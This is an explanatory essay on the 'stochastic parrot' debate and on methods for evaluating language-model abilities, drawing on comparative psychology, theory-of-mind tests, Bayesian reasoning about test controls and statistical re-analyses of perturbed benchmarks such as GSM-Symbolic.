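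Some researchers also cited Bender and Koller's argument about meaning as if it were a finding about performance. Bowman finds the argument convincing under some definitions of meaning but not others. Under the definitions that support it, a program could build a detailed model of the world from text, use it to translate every sentence, and still have no access to meaning, so these definitions can't be used to predict how well the program translates. Yet one 2021 paper cited Bender and Koller as proof that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, and used this to motivate a training technique that still relied on form alone.

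Bowman expects underclaiming to make researchers less influential. A company whose hiring software works well has little reason to believe researchers who say the software doesn't understand language. It may then ignore the same researchers when they warn, correctly, that the software is biased. Bowman also fears that governments and researchers will prepare badly for more powerful systems if the field doesn't admit its progress. Both predictions are plausible, but the paper's evidence consists of examples of misleading citations in other papers. Bowman gives no example of a company that stopped listening to researchers for this reason.

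### What "trained to predict words" leaves open

Even someone who knows the latest results can underestimate a model by reasoning that developers trained it to predict words, so predicting words is all it can do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that base models are trained this way but rejects the conclusion. In Lin's view, "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and synthetic text, and became misleading when people turned it into a general theory of what models are.

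The conclusion doesn't follow, because the training penalty depends only on a network's probabilities, not on how it calculates them. Suppose a network's training text contains every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. The network could store all 10,000 answers, or it could learn the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Both solutions would receive the same penalty, but the stored answers would be useless for adding three-digit numbers. Which solution a real network finds depends on its size, design and data, so finding out requires examining or testing it.

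Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the general mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a system can't have a complex ability because it can be described in simple, low-level terms. By this reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. The argument works only with further evidence that such a system can't have the ability. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, adds that the low-level description often explains too little. A model predicts the next token whether it is writing about baseball or baking, so next-token prediction can't explain why the outputs differ. A fuller explanation would have to include how the network has learned to relate tokens to one another.

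Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander also draws on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. If the theory is right, people are predictors too, yet they can do mathematics. Neuroscientists still debate how much of the brain the theory explains, but the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it.

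Beyond these analogies, Alexander's best evidence comes from inside a language model. Researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-word prediction. They found that the network represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions. It compares this count with the expected length of the line by, in effect, rotating the curve. Prediction training had therefore produced something like a counting mechanism. This shows that a next-word predictor can contain more than a record of which words follow which, though one narrow task can't show that models reason well about chemistry or law.

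The training task can still cause particular weaknesses. Alexander accepts that people and AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses because of what shaped them, and McCoy and colleagues designed their tests on a similar assumption. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces a failure in planning to next-word training rather than to the transformer design. During training, the network sees the correct earlier words of every answer, so it can learn to continue a plan without learning to make one. But the paper also discusses evidence that spelling out the intermediate steps in the training text lets models learn some multi-step tasks they otherwise couldn't. This suggests a specific weakness that better training can reduce, rather than a general limit on what word prediction can achieve.

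Lin also objects to judging a finished product by its training task. GeneGPT, for example, which connects OpenAI's Codex model to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A defender of the parrot view could fairly say that the databases supplied the knowledge, and Mitchell already excludes such systems from the label. The result still matters to anyone predicting a product's abilities from those of its language model alone.

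In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a statistically insignificant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, doctors and the model made separate assessments, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Someone who saw only the first comparison might have concluded that GPT-4 could contribute little to diagnosis.

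### Images, rewards and grounding

In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges argues that the case against language models learning meaning no longer applies to the systems people use, because their training meets Bender and Koller's own conditions for grounding, a connection between words and something outside language. Developers now train leading models on images as well as text, and reward them for code that passes tests and for proofs that a computer accepts. Bender and Koller recognised this kind of evidence in Java unit tests, and developers now use it on a much larger scale.

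Gyges says that if the argument covers only models trained to predict text, it is irrelevant to most current systems, "like proving that telegraphs cannot carry video, so TVs are impossible". If defenders do apply it to current systems, Gyges says, they are going beyond its premises.

This is convincing as a point about scope, but Gyges also claims that Bender and Koller's argument, taken literally, implies that modern models do have meaning. That doesn't follow, because Bender and Koller said only that a system could *conceivably* learn meaning from such data, which doesn't prove that any model has. Grounding in one subject also may not carry over to another. A program that passes its tests gives a model evidence about what code does, but not about how to fight off a bear.

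Bender's side could reply that any understanding gained this way is extremely limited. A reward may be a single number recording whether a program passed. A captioned photograph shows what a rope looks like, but not how it feels when it takes a weight or why someone would mention it. Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of speakers' intentions, and a pass mark gives little information about those. Human ratings give more, since they depend on whether an answer did what the user wanted.

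Gyges argues that much human understanding is just as indirect. Nearly everyone learns what *habeas corpus* means from other words rather than by being detained, although they have usually learned some of those words through experience. On text-only models, Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, who found that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity increases with scale. This would be surprising if networks learned nothing about the world from text.

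The reply about thin understanding also gives up part of the original position. Grounding can be thin or rich, whereas under the 2021 definition language models work "without any reference to meaning". The weaker claim is more useful to a tester, because someone who thinks a model's grasp of ropes is thin should be able to name questions about ropes that it will get wrong.

### Whether defenders change their claims

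Critics accuse defenders of the view of switching claims when a prediction fails. For example, a sceptic might say that a model can't give usable instructions for building a catapult because it doesn't know what a rope is. If the instructions work, the sceptic then says that the model still doesn't mean anything by them. The first claim was a prediction about performance, while the second depends on a definition of meaning. A sceptic can reasonably believe both, but should admit that the prediction failed.

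Defenders can reply that different people are making different claims. Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, no longer emphasise the same things. Mitchell separates language models from AI systems, while Bender rejects the category of artificial intelligence. Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping protein-structure prediction with chess programs and chatbots is part of a marketing pitch. Salvaggio calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested" and presents a reading of it as a personal interpretation.

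Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, criticise both people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and people who soften their criticism as the models improve. They see the issue as "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and they use the metaphor to ask what people lose when they delegate thinking to a machine. Their argument never depended on models performing badly, so a better benchmark score wouldn't change their minds, and their position isn't a retreat from Bender and Koller's predictions.

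To prove the charge, a critic would have to show that the same person abandoned one claim for another without saying so. Gyges mainly objects to how people use the phrase in public, where it is hard to tell who has changed position. The criticism of the phrase itself is stronger. If one person uses it to predict failure and another uses it to object to who bears the burdens, a tester learns very little from "this model is a stochastic parrot." The tester can avoid this problem by writing down the exact claim and the result that would count against it before running the experiment.

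### Underestimation and regulation

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) say the parrot metaphor suited early language models but has become harmful. They argue that reasoning models can solve problems by imitating how people think aloud, checking the results and trying again, even if the models don't understand the subject as people do. They warn that members of the public who see these models as parrots may underestimate them and become more vulnerable to the risks of using them, and that the image "might dampen the demand for regulation". They offer no data on either effect.

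Gyges gives examples of harm that depends on models working well. Students can hand in essays they didn't write because language models often write acceptable ones. According to a report Gyges quotes, the Chinese government uses models in minority languages to increase surveillance of ethnic minorities. People who believe such systems can't work have little reason to oppose them.

But the 2021 paper is evidence against a simple link between the parrot view and weak regulation. Bender and colleagues granted that large language models had improved on various tasks, but still recommended that developers first consider environmental impact and financial cost, document their training data, and check before building a model that it serves the people it will affect. Many of the harms they feared also require only fluent text. For example, a company can fill the web with false articles using a model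 that understands nothing. A hospital that holds the parrot view might also restrict a chatbot for that reason.

Academic publishers' rules on AI show a similar pattern. Lin quotes a psychology association's policy warning that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this wording draws attention away from how an author used the system and checked its output. If so, the parrot view has made the policy less precise but hasn't stopped the association from having one. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose AI use. The analysis found no detectable difference in rates of AI-assisted writing between journals with policies and those without.

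Underestimating a model probably matters most for dangers that grow with its abilities, such as its usefulness for surveillance. Researchers could test Kempt and Lavie's claim by randomly assigning people to read either that a system is a parrot or that it can reason, then asking how much they would trust it and what rules they want. Their answers might well be different for rules against unreliable products than for rules against highly capable ones.

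### What remains of the tests

Most of these arguments are against conclusions people draw from the parrot view, and do little to undermine the tests it inspired. Millière and Buckner even suggest taking a similar view as a null hypothesis and looking for evidence to refute it. Their null hypothesis is that language models work like "Blockhead", an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous store of prepared answers. They believe the evidence does refute this hypothesis, but they take it seriously because neural networks can memorise huge amounts of data. In one experiment, networks learned the answers to randomly labelled examples, where there was no rule to discover.

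Lin likewise recommends checking whether an ability survives small changes to the task, and Kempt and Lavie still describe the reasoning of current models as brittle. The main exception is Bowman's criticism of questions selected because a model fails them, which does affect what a test can measure. Bowman still doesn't ask researchers to stop looking for failures, only to report what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. By this standard, McCoy and colleagues could still report GPT-4's low scores on ciphers, but they would have to add that o1 later did much better. Nobody could cite the old scores as proof that language models can't decode ciphers.

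## The case for testing without a default assumption

Researchers who want to avoid underclaiming don't have to assume that a model is capable. They can start without favouring any explanation, list the ways the model might have produced its answers, and look for tests where those explanations predict different results. People who take this approach borrow much of it from comparative psychology, where researchers have argued since the nineteenth century about how readily to credit animals with human abilities.

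### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music, answering by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrot paper) retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Observers first suspected the trainer of giving Hans the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away. In 1904, an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

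The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for slight changes in the questioner's expression that came when it was time to stop tapping. Pfungst made the same expressions himself, even when he tried not to.

To know what to test, Pfungst needed a specific rival explanation that predicted the horse Hans would fail when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He couldn't have worked out that test from a general presumption against clever horses. The experiments also revealed that Hans had a real skill, reading human faces, which nobody had set out to study.

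Finding the right rival explanation can take years. In 2007, researchers reported that babies as young as six months prefer helpful characters. The babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes struggle up a hill. A helper pushed it to the top in one scene, and a hinderer pushed it back down in another. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper.

The researchers had checked whether babies just liked upward movement. But in 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but not in the hindering scene. When this group varied the bouncing, the babies preferred the character from the scene with the bounce, and when the climber bounced in both scenes they showed no preference. The 2007 study's lead author replied with experiments suggesting that the second group's staging had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated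 the original study with many more babies and found no significant preference. Melanie Mitchell uses the case to show how psychologists keep testing one another's explanations, which AI researchers rarely do.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule that an animal's action should not be attributed to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could account for it. His dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what worked, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches.

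Psychologists still use the rule, which they call Morgan's canon. They often try to rule out associative learning before they credit an animal with something like causal reasoning. In associative learning, an animal links events that occur together or repeats actions that bring rewards. The parrot view can serve as a similar rule for language models, with pattern completion as the lower faculty and reasoning as the higher one.

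Morgan didn't defend his canon on grounds of simplicity, as most people do today, and warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Halina (2026) explains in *Morgan's Canon* that simplicity can also support opposite conclusions. A researcher who wants to assume as few mental processes as possible will credit a chimpanzee with associative learning alone. One who wants to assume as few evolutionary changes as possible might add human-like causal learning, because chimpanzees and people are close relatives. The same problem arises with a network that learns to add, since storing every answer requires no reasoning but a rule for carrying takes far less space.

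Halina thinks the canon can still be useful in a narrower form. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out that explanation before inferring anything more sophisticated. The same applies to language models, because they can memorise answers or, like BERT in Niven and Kao's experiment, rely on word cues. This justifies testing for known shortcuts, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model which passes those tests is using some other, unspecified shortcut.

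### "No ability" as the null hypothesis

Psychologists often apply the canon in experiments by making "the animal lacks this ability" the null hypothesis, the assumption they keep unless the data contradict it. The practice gets some of its authority from statistics, where a null hypothesis makes a definite prediction. If a model guesses on 100 questions with four options each, it will get about 25 right and reach 40 less than once in a thousand attempts. A score of 40 is therefore strong evidence against guessing.

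The claim that a model is completing patterns doesn't predict a particular score. The model could score 25 or 95, depending on which patterns its training text contained. In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina (2018) call hypotheses like this "pseudo-nulls". They argue that researchers have no good reason to accept one by default, because it lacks the mathematical and experimental setting that justifies doing so for a statistical null.

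In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss examine the common belief that a false positive, which credits an animal with an ability it lacks, is worse than a false negative. This preference seems reasonable when researchers only fail to find an ability, because they have then claimed nothing. But they often go further and claim that animals lack the ability. For instance, Andrews and Huss quote a 2008 paper on humans' capacity to reinterpret the world in symbols, which states that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". If other animals do have this capacity, that claim is as wrong as a false positive.

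Andrews and Huss present sceptics with a dilemma. If failing to reject the null hypothesis only leaves the question open, caution does little harm, but nothing makes "no ability" the natural null. One textbook recommends choosing the dullest outcome, but people disagree about which outcome that is, since some would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds and others would be amazed if our closest relatives couldn't. If researchers instead accept the null hypothesis when they fail to reject it, they may choose "no ability" as the null, but wrongly concluding that an ability is absent is no safer than wrongly concluding that it is present.

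The journal article *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014) attributes the resulting bias to misuse of the statistical method, not to the method itself. Anthropectomy, from the Greek for cutting out the human, is the article's word for wrongly denying that an animal has a human-like property. Testers of language models make the same mistake when they go from "this test gives us no reason to think GPT-4 can do it" to "GPT-4 can't do it".

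Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, traces the bias partly to the choice of null hypothesis. Even researchers who worry equally about wrongly crediting an ability and wrongly denying one will favour "no ability" if their method assumes it until evidence overturns it. In the published version, Mikhalevich recommends starting from the hypothesis with the most evidence behind it, not the most parsimonious one. In a test of a current reasoning model on school algebra, the null hypothesis would then be that the model can do the algebra.

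Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, considers this an improvement but objects that a hypothesis would gain the same privileged status "whether it wins by an inch or a mile". Dacey's alternative, the clearest statement of the third position, is to have no default at all. Researchers would still use statistical nulls to rule out chance, but would then ask which explanation best accounts for all the evidence. They would have to decide which explanations to consider and how plausible each one is, and those choices can be biased too. Byrne's *In Defense of Fishing* (2021) suggests that researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting more and better observations before they set up a test. For language models, this could mean reading many ordinary transcripts before writing a benchmark.

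### The burden of proof for language models

The dispute reached language models through tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed some of these tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate", the correct word for what Sam believes is in the bag.

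Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 97% when a trusted friend had told Sam about the popcorn, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. It did better on another question about the transparent bag, giving 58% to "popcorn" as the food Sam loves eating. Ullman had at first reported a failure there too, apparently because an extra space in the prompt reversed the answer, which is also a sign of how fragile the model's performance was.

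Ullman concludes from these failures that testers should start by "presuming strongly" that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none, even in the wind. Ullman also thinks a single failure can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because it may have memorised the easy answers. Even if a later model passed every variation, Ullman thinks a researcher could reasonably deny that it had theory of mind, because we judge minds partly by how they produce their behaviour.

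People's habit of seeing minds everywhere is a good reason to distrust impressions from a chat window, but a weaker reason to distrust a test with fixed right answers, where a control can guard against error better than a default assumption. The multiplication example is convincing because memorised tables and a general method would both give the right answer to 5 × 5. But many people who know long multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong without pencil and paper, so a model's failure on it is less conclusive evidence of memorisation than it looks. Ullman's last point means that no result on a behavioural test could count against the sceptical view, so only evidence about a model's inner workings could change a sceptic's mind.

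Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated what caused the failures. They listed the inferences a reader must make in the transparent-container story, then spelled them out one at a time to see which ones the model had failed to make. The model had to choose between two foods, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored about 20% on the altered story, which means it was systematically choosing the food named on the label. Saying that anyone could see inside made no difference. Saying that the character looked at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%.

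Pi and colleagues then checked whether any extra sentence would have helped. GPT-4 scored only 27% when the added sentence said that the character recognised what the *label* said, and 56% when it said that she "visualized" the contents. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble getting from looking at something to recognising it. A sceptic could object that the successful sentence spared the model some of the mind-reading by stating what the character knew. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models go beyond mere pattern matching but lack robust, human-like theory of mind. A tester who had assumed at the start that the models had theory of mind, or that they only matched patterns, would have had less reason to look for the missing step.

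Ullman's later work also focuses less on where to place the burden of proof. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. Researchers who say that models have it usually mean that models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it usually mean that models don't reach the answers in the same way, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether an animal or child recognises its own reflection, but it wouldn't recognise itself. Its success wouldn't show that the test is useless for children.

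### Human standards for a different kind of system

Like Andrews and Huss, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, worry about mistaken denials. They point out that psychologists studying people separate competence from performance in both directions. A student who cheats may pass without knowing the subject, and an anxious student may fail despite knowing it. They say AI researchers almost always apply the distinction only to successes. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating models as human, but quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

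They describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias, the habit of holding models to human standards without good reason. One is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. A model may fail because the test also demands something irrelevant, as happened in several studies of grammar and analogy, or because it has too little room to work through its answer. Two processes inside the network can also interfere with each other. In one experiment on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, a small network had already learned a general method but still gave wrong answers because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method.

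The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's success because the model didn't work the way a person would. Suppose a network adds numbers by a reliable general method that no human uses. Millière and Rathkopf would say that it can add, unlike a network that only looks up memorised sums. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' interest in whether models compute as people do. That question matters to a psychologist who wants to use the model to study people, but a tester who wants to know if the model will handle new problems should care more about how general the method is.

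Testers can use auxiliary factors to excuse every failure, just as they can use an unspecified shortcut to explain away every success. In both cases, the remedy is to test the explanation. If confusing instructions caused a low score, for example, the score should rise when someone rewrites them without giving away the answer. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers can sometimes settle the question by examining the network itself.

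Melanie Mitchell's proposals for testing "alien" intelligences, which include babies and animals as well as machines, address the risks of both overestimating and underestimating their abilities. She recommends that testers watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, run controls for rival explanations, and vary familiar problems. She also recommends asking how a system reached its answers, separating performance from competence, and studying its mistakes.

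Mitchell's group tried some of this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models the grids as text, with numbers for colours, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Their other rules were wrong or relied on accidental features such as the number codes, so accuracy alone overstated their abstract reasoning. The models did badly when given the grids as images, but accuracy understated their reasoning in some cases, where they stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

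Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, go further and propose replacing human intelligence and personality tests with tests built for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a less drastic change called signature testing. Researchers look for the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases that each explanation predicts, not only whether an animal succeeds. McCoy and colleagues do this for next-word prediction when they compare likely and unlikely answers, and a tester can make the same comparisons without adopting the parrot view.

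### How much a pass should change a tester's mind

Bayes' rule shows how a tester's starting view and the design of a test combine. Suppose a model either has an ability or relies on a shortcut, and a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that it has the ability. A competent model passes the test 90% of the time, and a shortcut passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is competent is

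P(competent | pass) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.11

Of 100 such models, 10 are competent, and nine of those pass. The other 90 use the shortcut, and 72 of them pass. Nine of the 81 models that pass are therefore competent, so a pass raises the tester's confidence that a model is competent only from 10% to 11%.

Suppose the tester now adds a control, such as hiding the questioner's face from Clever Hans, so that the shortcut works only 10% of the time. Nine competent models still pass, but only nine of the 90 others do. A pass now raises the probability of competence to 50%. A second tester who started at 50% would move to 53% without the control and to 90% with it. The table also shows the probabilities after the model passes a second test of the same kind, assuming the two results are independent.

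| Starting view | One pass, no control | One pass, with control | Two passes, no control | Two passes, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 50% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% | 56% | 99% |

After one pass, using the control raises the sceptical tester's estimate about as much as starting from 50% would have. After two, the design of the test matters much more than the starting view. The sceptic with a good control is at 90%, while the neutral tester without one is at 56%. The control also reduces the gap between the two testers from 40 percentage points to about 9, whereas without it the gap stays about the same.

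How much a failure shows also depends on the test. If the neutral tester's model fails the controlled test, the probability that it is competent falls from 50% to 10%. If the instructions are so confusing that even a competent model passes only half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 36%. Auxiliary oversight amounts to treating a failure on the confusing test as if it had happened on the controlled one.

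On these numbers, Ullman's claim that one failure can outweigh twenty successes depends on whether the successes are independent. Without a control, each pass multiplies the odds of competence by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Twenty independent passes would multiply them by about 10.5, and one failure on the controlled test would divide them by 9, so the two would nearly cancel out. But twenty similar stories aren't independent, because a shortcut that works on one will probably work on the others. Passing all twenty may therefore count for little more than a single pass, and the failure would then outweigh them. Likewise, twenty failures caused by the same confusing instruction count for little more than one.

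In real tests, testers have to estimate how often a shortcut would succeed, and there may be several shortcuts they haven't thought of, as with the bouncing climber. But they can at least state their estimates, and someone else can check them by building a program that uses the shortcut and running it on the test.

### When one error costs more than the other

Someone who has to act on a test result also needs to know what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model has an ability, A the cost of wrongly saying "it can", and B the cost of wrongly saying "it cannot". Acting as if the model has the ability has the lower expected cost when

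(1 − p) × A < p × B, or p > A / (A + B)

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check drug doses without supervision, and wrongly trusting it would do nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The hospital should require a probability above 90% that the model can do the job. If a security team wants to know whether a model can break into its network, and wrongly dismissing the threat would do nine times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, the team should prepare at any probability above 10%. At a probability of 50%, the hospital should act as if its model can't check doses and the security team should act as if the model can break in, even though neither has misread the evidence.

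The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this kind of reasoning to the philosophers Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas, who argued that scientists need practical and ethical values to decide how much evidence is enough. Jonathan Birch applies it to animal welfare, where wrongly denying that a species can suffer may lead to large-scale cruelty. Birch proposed treating an order of animals as sentient if researchers find one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Agreeing that the consequences of error matter still leaves room to dispute the threshold, as one critic considered Birch's too low and another thought it too high for cases where many weak signs point the same way.

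The harm a mistake would do can justify presuming that a model lacks an ability when a hospital is about to rely on it, and presuming that it has the ability when a security team is preparing for misuse. It can't justify the same presumption for every use. Testers can serve both groups by reporting, before they give a verdict, how the model did with and without each control and how often they would expect a model using a shortcut to pass.

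## Do high scores survive changes to familiar problems?

A language model can score well on a benchmark because it can solve the problems, because its training data included them, or because it has learned which surface patterns go with which answers. Researchers use perturbation tests to try to distinguish these explanations. They have changed names and numbers, added irrelevant sentences, written new problems of the same difficulty, altered the rules, disguised the vocabulary and rephrased the questions, then checked whether scores fell. Any of these changes can accidentally make a problem harder or less clear, and much of the argument about the results is over whether that happened.

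### New names and numbers

Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only basic arithmetic. By mid-2024 the best models solved over 95% of them, but the questions had been online for three years, so the models may have seen them in training.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates. In one problem, someone has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions that keep the answer correct. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 new sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

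Most models did worse on the new versions. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% on the original 100 questions to an average of 82.1%, and Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models don't reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

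However, the new numbers were often larger, which makes arithmetic mistakes more likely. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original 62. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed this out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition and estimated its chance of getting all the sums in this problem right as 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

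Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b's answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At these rates, it would have a 95.7% chance of getting every calculation right in an original problem with four calculations, and a 93.4% chance in a new version. On this estimate, arithmetic errors explain about 2 points of Gemma2-9b's 8-point fall.

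### How large a fall has to be

Before looking for an explanation, a tester needs to know whether a fall could be due to chance. Suppose a model scores p₁ on n₁ original questions and p₂ on n₂ altered ones. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If a score falls from 90% to 85% with 100 questions in each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0009 + 0.001275), or about 4.7 percentage points. The fall is barely more than one standard error, and researchers usually require at least two to call a difference statistically significant. With 5,000 questions in each version, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same fall would be more than seven standard errors.

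GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 new questions, but they are versions of only 100 originals. For the same fall in score, the formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Nearly all of that error comes from the originals, so generating more versions would hardly reduce it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the score on the 100 original questions with the average of the 50 new sets, using a test that treats the original score as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, that average has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so the model's fall of 5.9 points looks like 12 standard errors. But if the original wording gave the model no advantage, the originals would be just one more set of 100 questions, and their score would vary as much as the scores on the new sets. Those scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the original score was only 1.7 standard deviations above their average. Chance alone would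 put about one model in 25 that high.

Ivanova and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in both scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Some of these differences may come from errors in the published table, which lists the same average (74.6%) and spread on the new questions for Llama3-8b and its instruction-trained version, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, also has the same average and spread as its instruction-trained version. When Ivanova and colleagues tested one model from each of seven families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

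Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, and someone who doesn't should always fail. On this view, chance shouldn't affect the score, so any variation counts against the model. Gemma2-9b solved some problems under one set of names and not another. This is better evidence of fragility than failures after the numbers in a problem are changed, since new names can't cause arithmetic slips. But people make careless mistakes on problems they understand, and Mirzadeh and colleagues assume, without measuring, that such mistakes are extremely rare.

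A better analysis would use the fact that each new question has a matching original. If b of n questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the standard error is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose that after 100 questions are changed, a model gets five wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and gets none right that it had previously missed. Its score falls by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If it loses ten and gains five, the score also falls by 5 points, but the standard error is 3.8. Judging the drop therefore requires knowing which answers changed as well as the two scores.

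Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that matches questions in this way and allows each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a statistically significant change, when about one would be expected by chance, so the effect is probably real for some models. Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

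The causes also seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's score no longer fell when it wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's no longer fell when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities first, which suggests that it had been matching numbers to the wrong objects. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. All 20 models have under 30 billion parameters, and none is recent, so these results support the parrot view only for some small, older models.

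### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell much more when they added an irrelevant detail to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

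On a full set of problems with irrelevant sentences added, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, compared with 94.9% without them. The reasoning model o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse than on the original questions. For several models, scores changed little when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant sentence.

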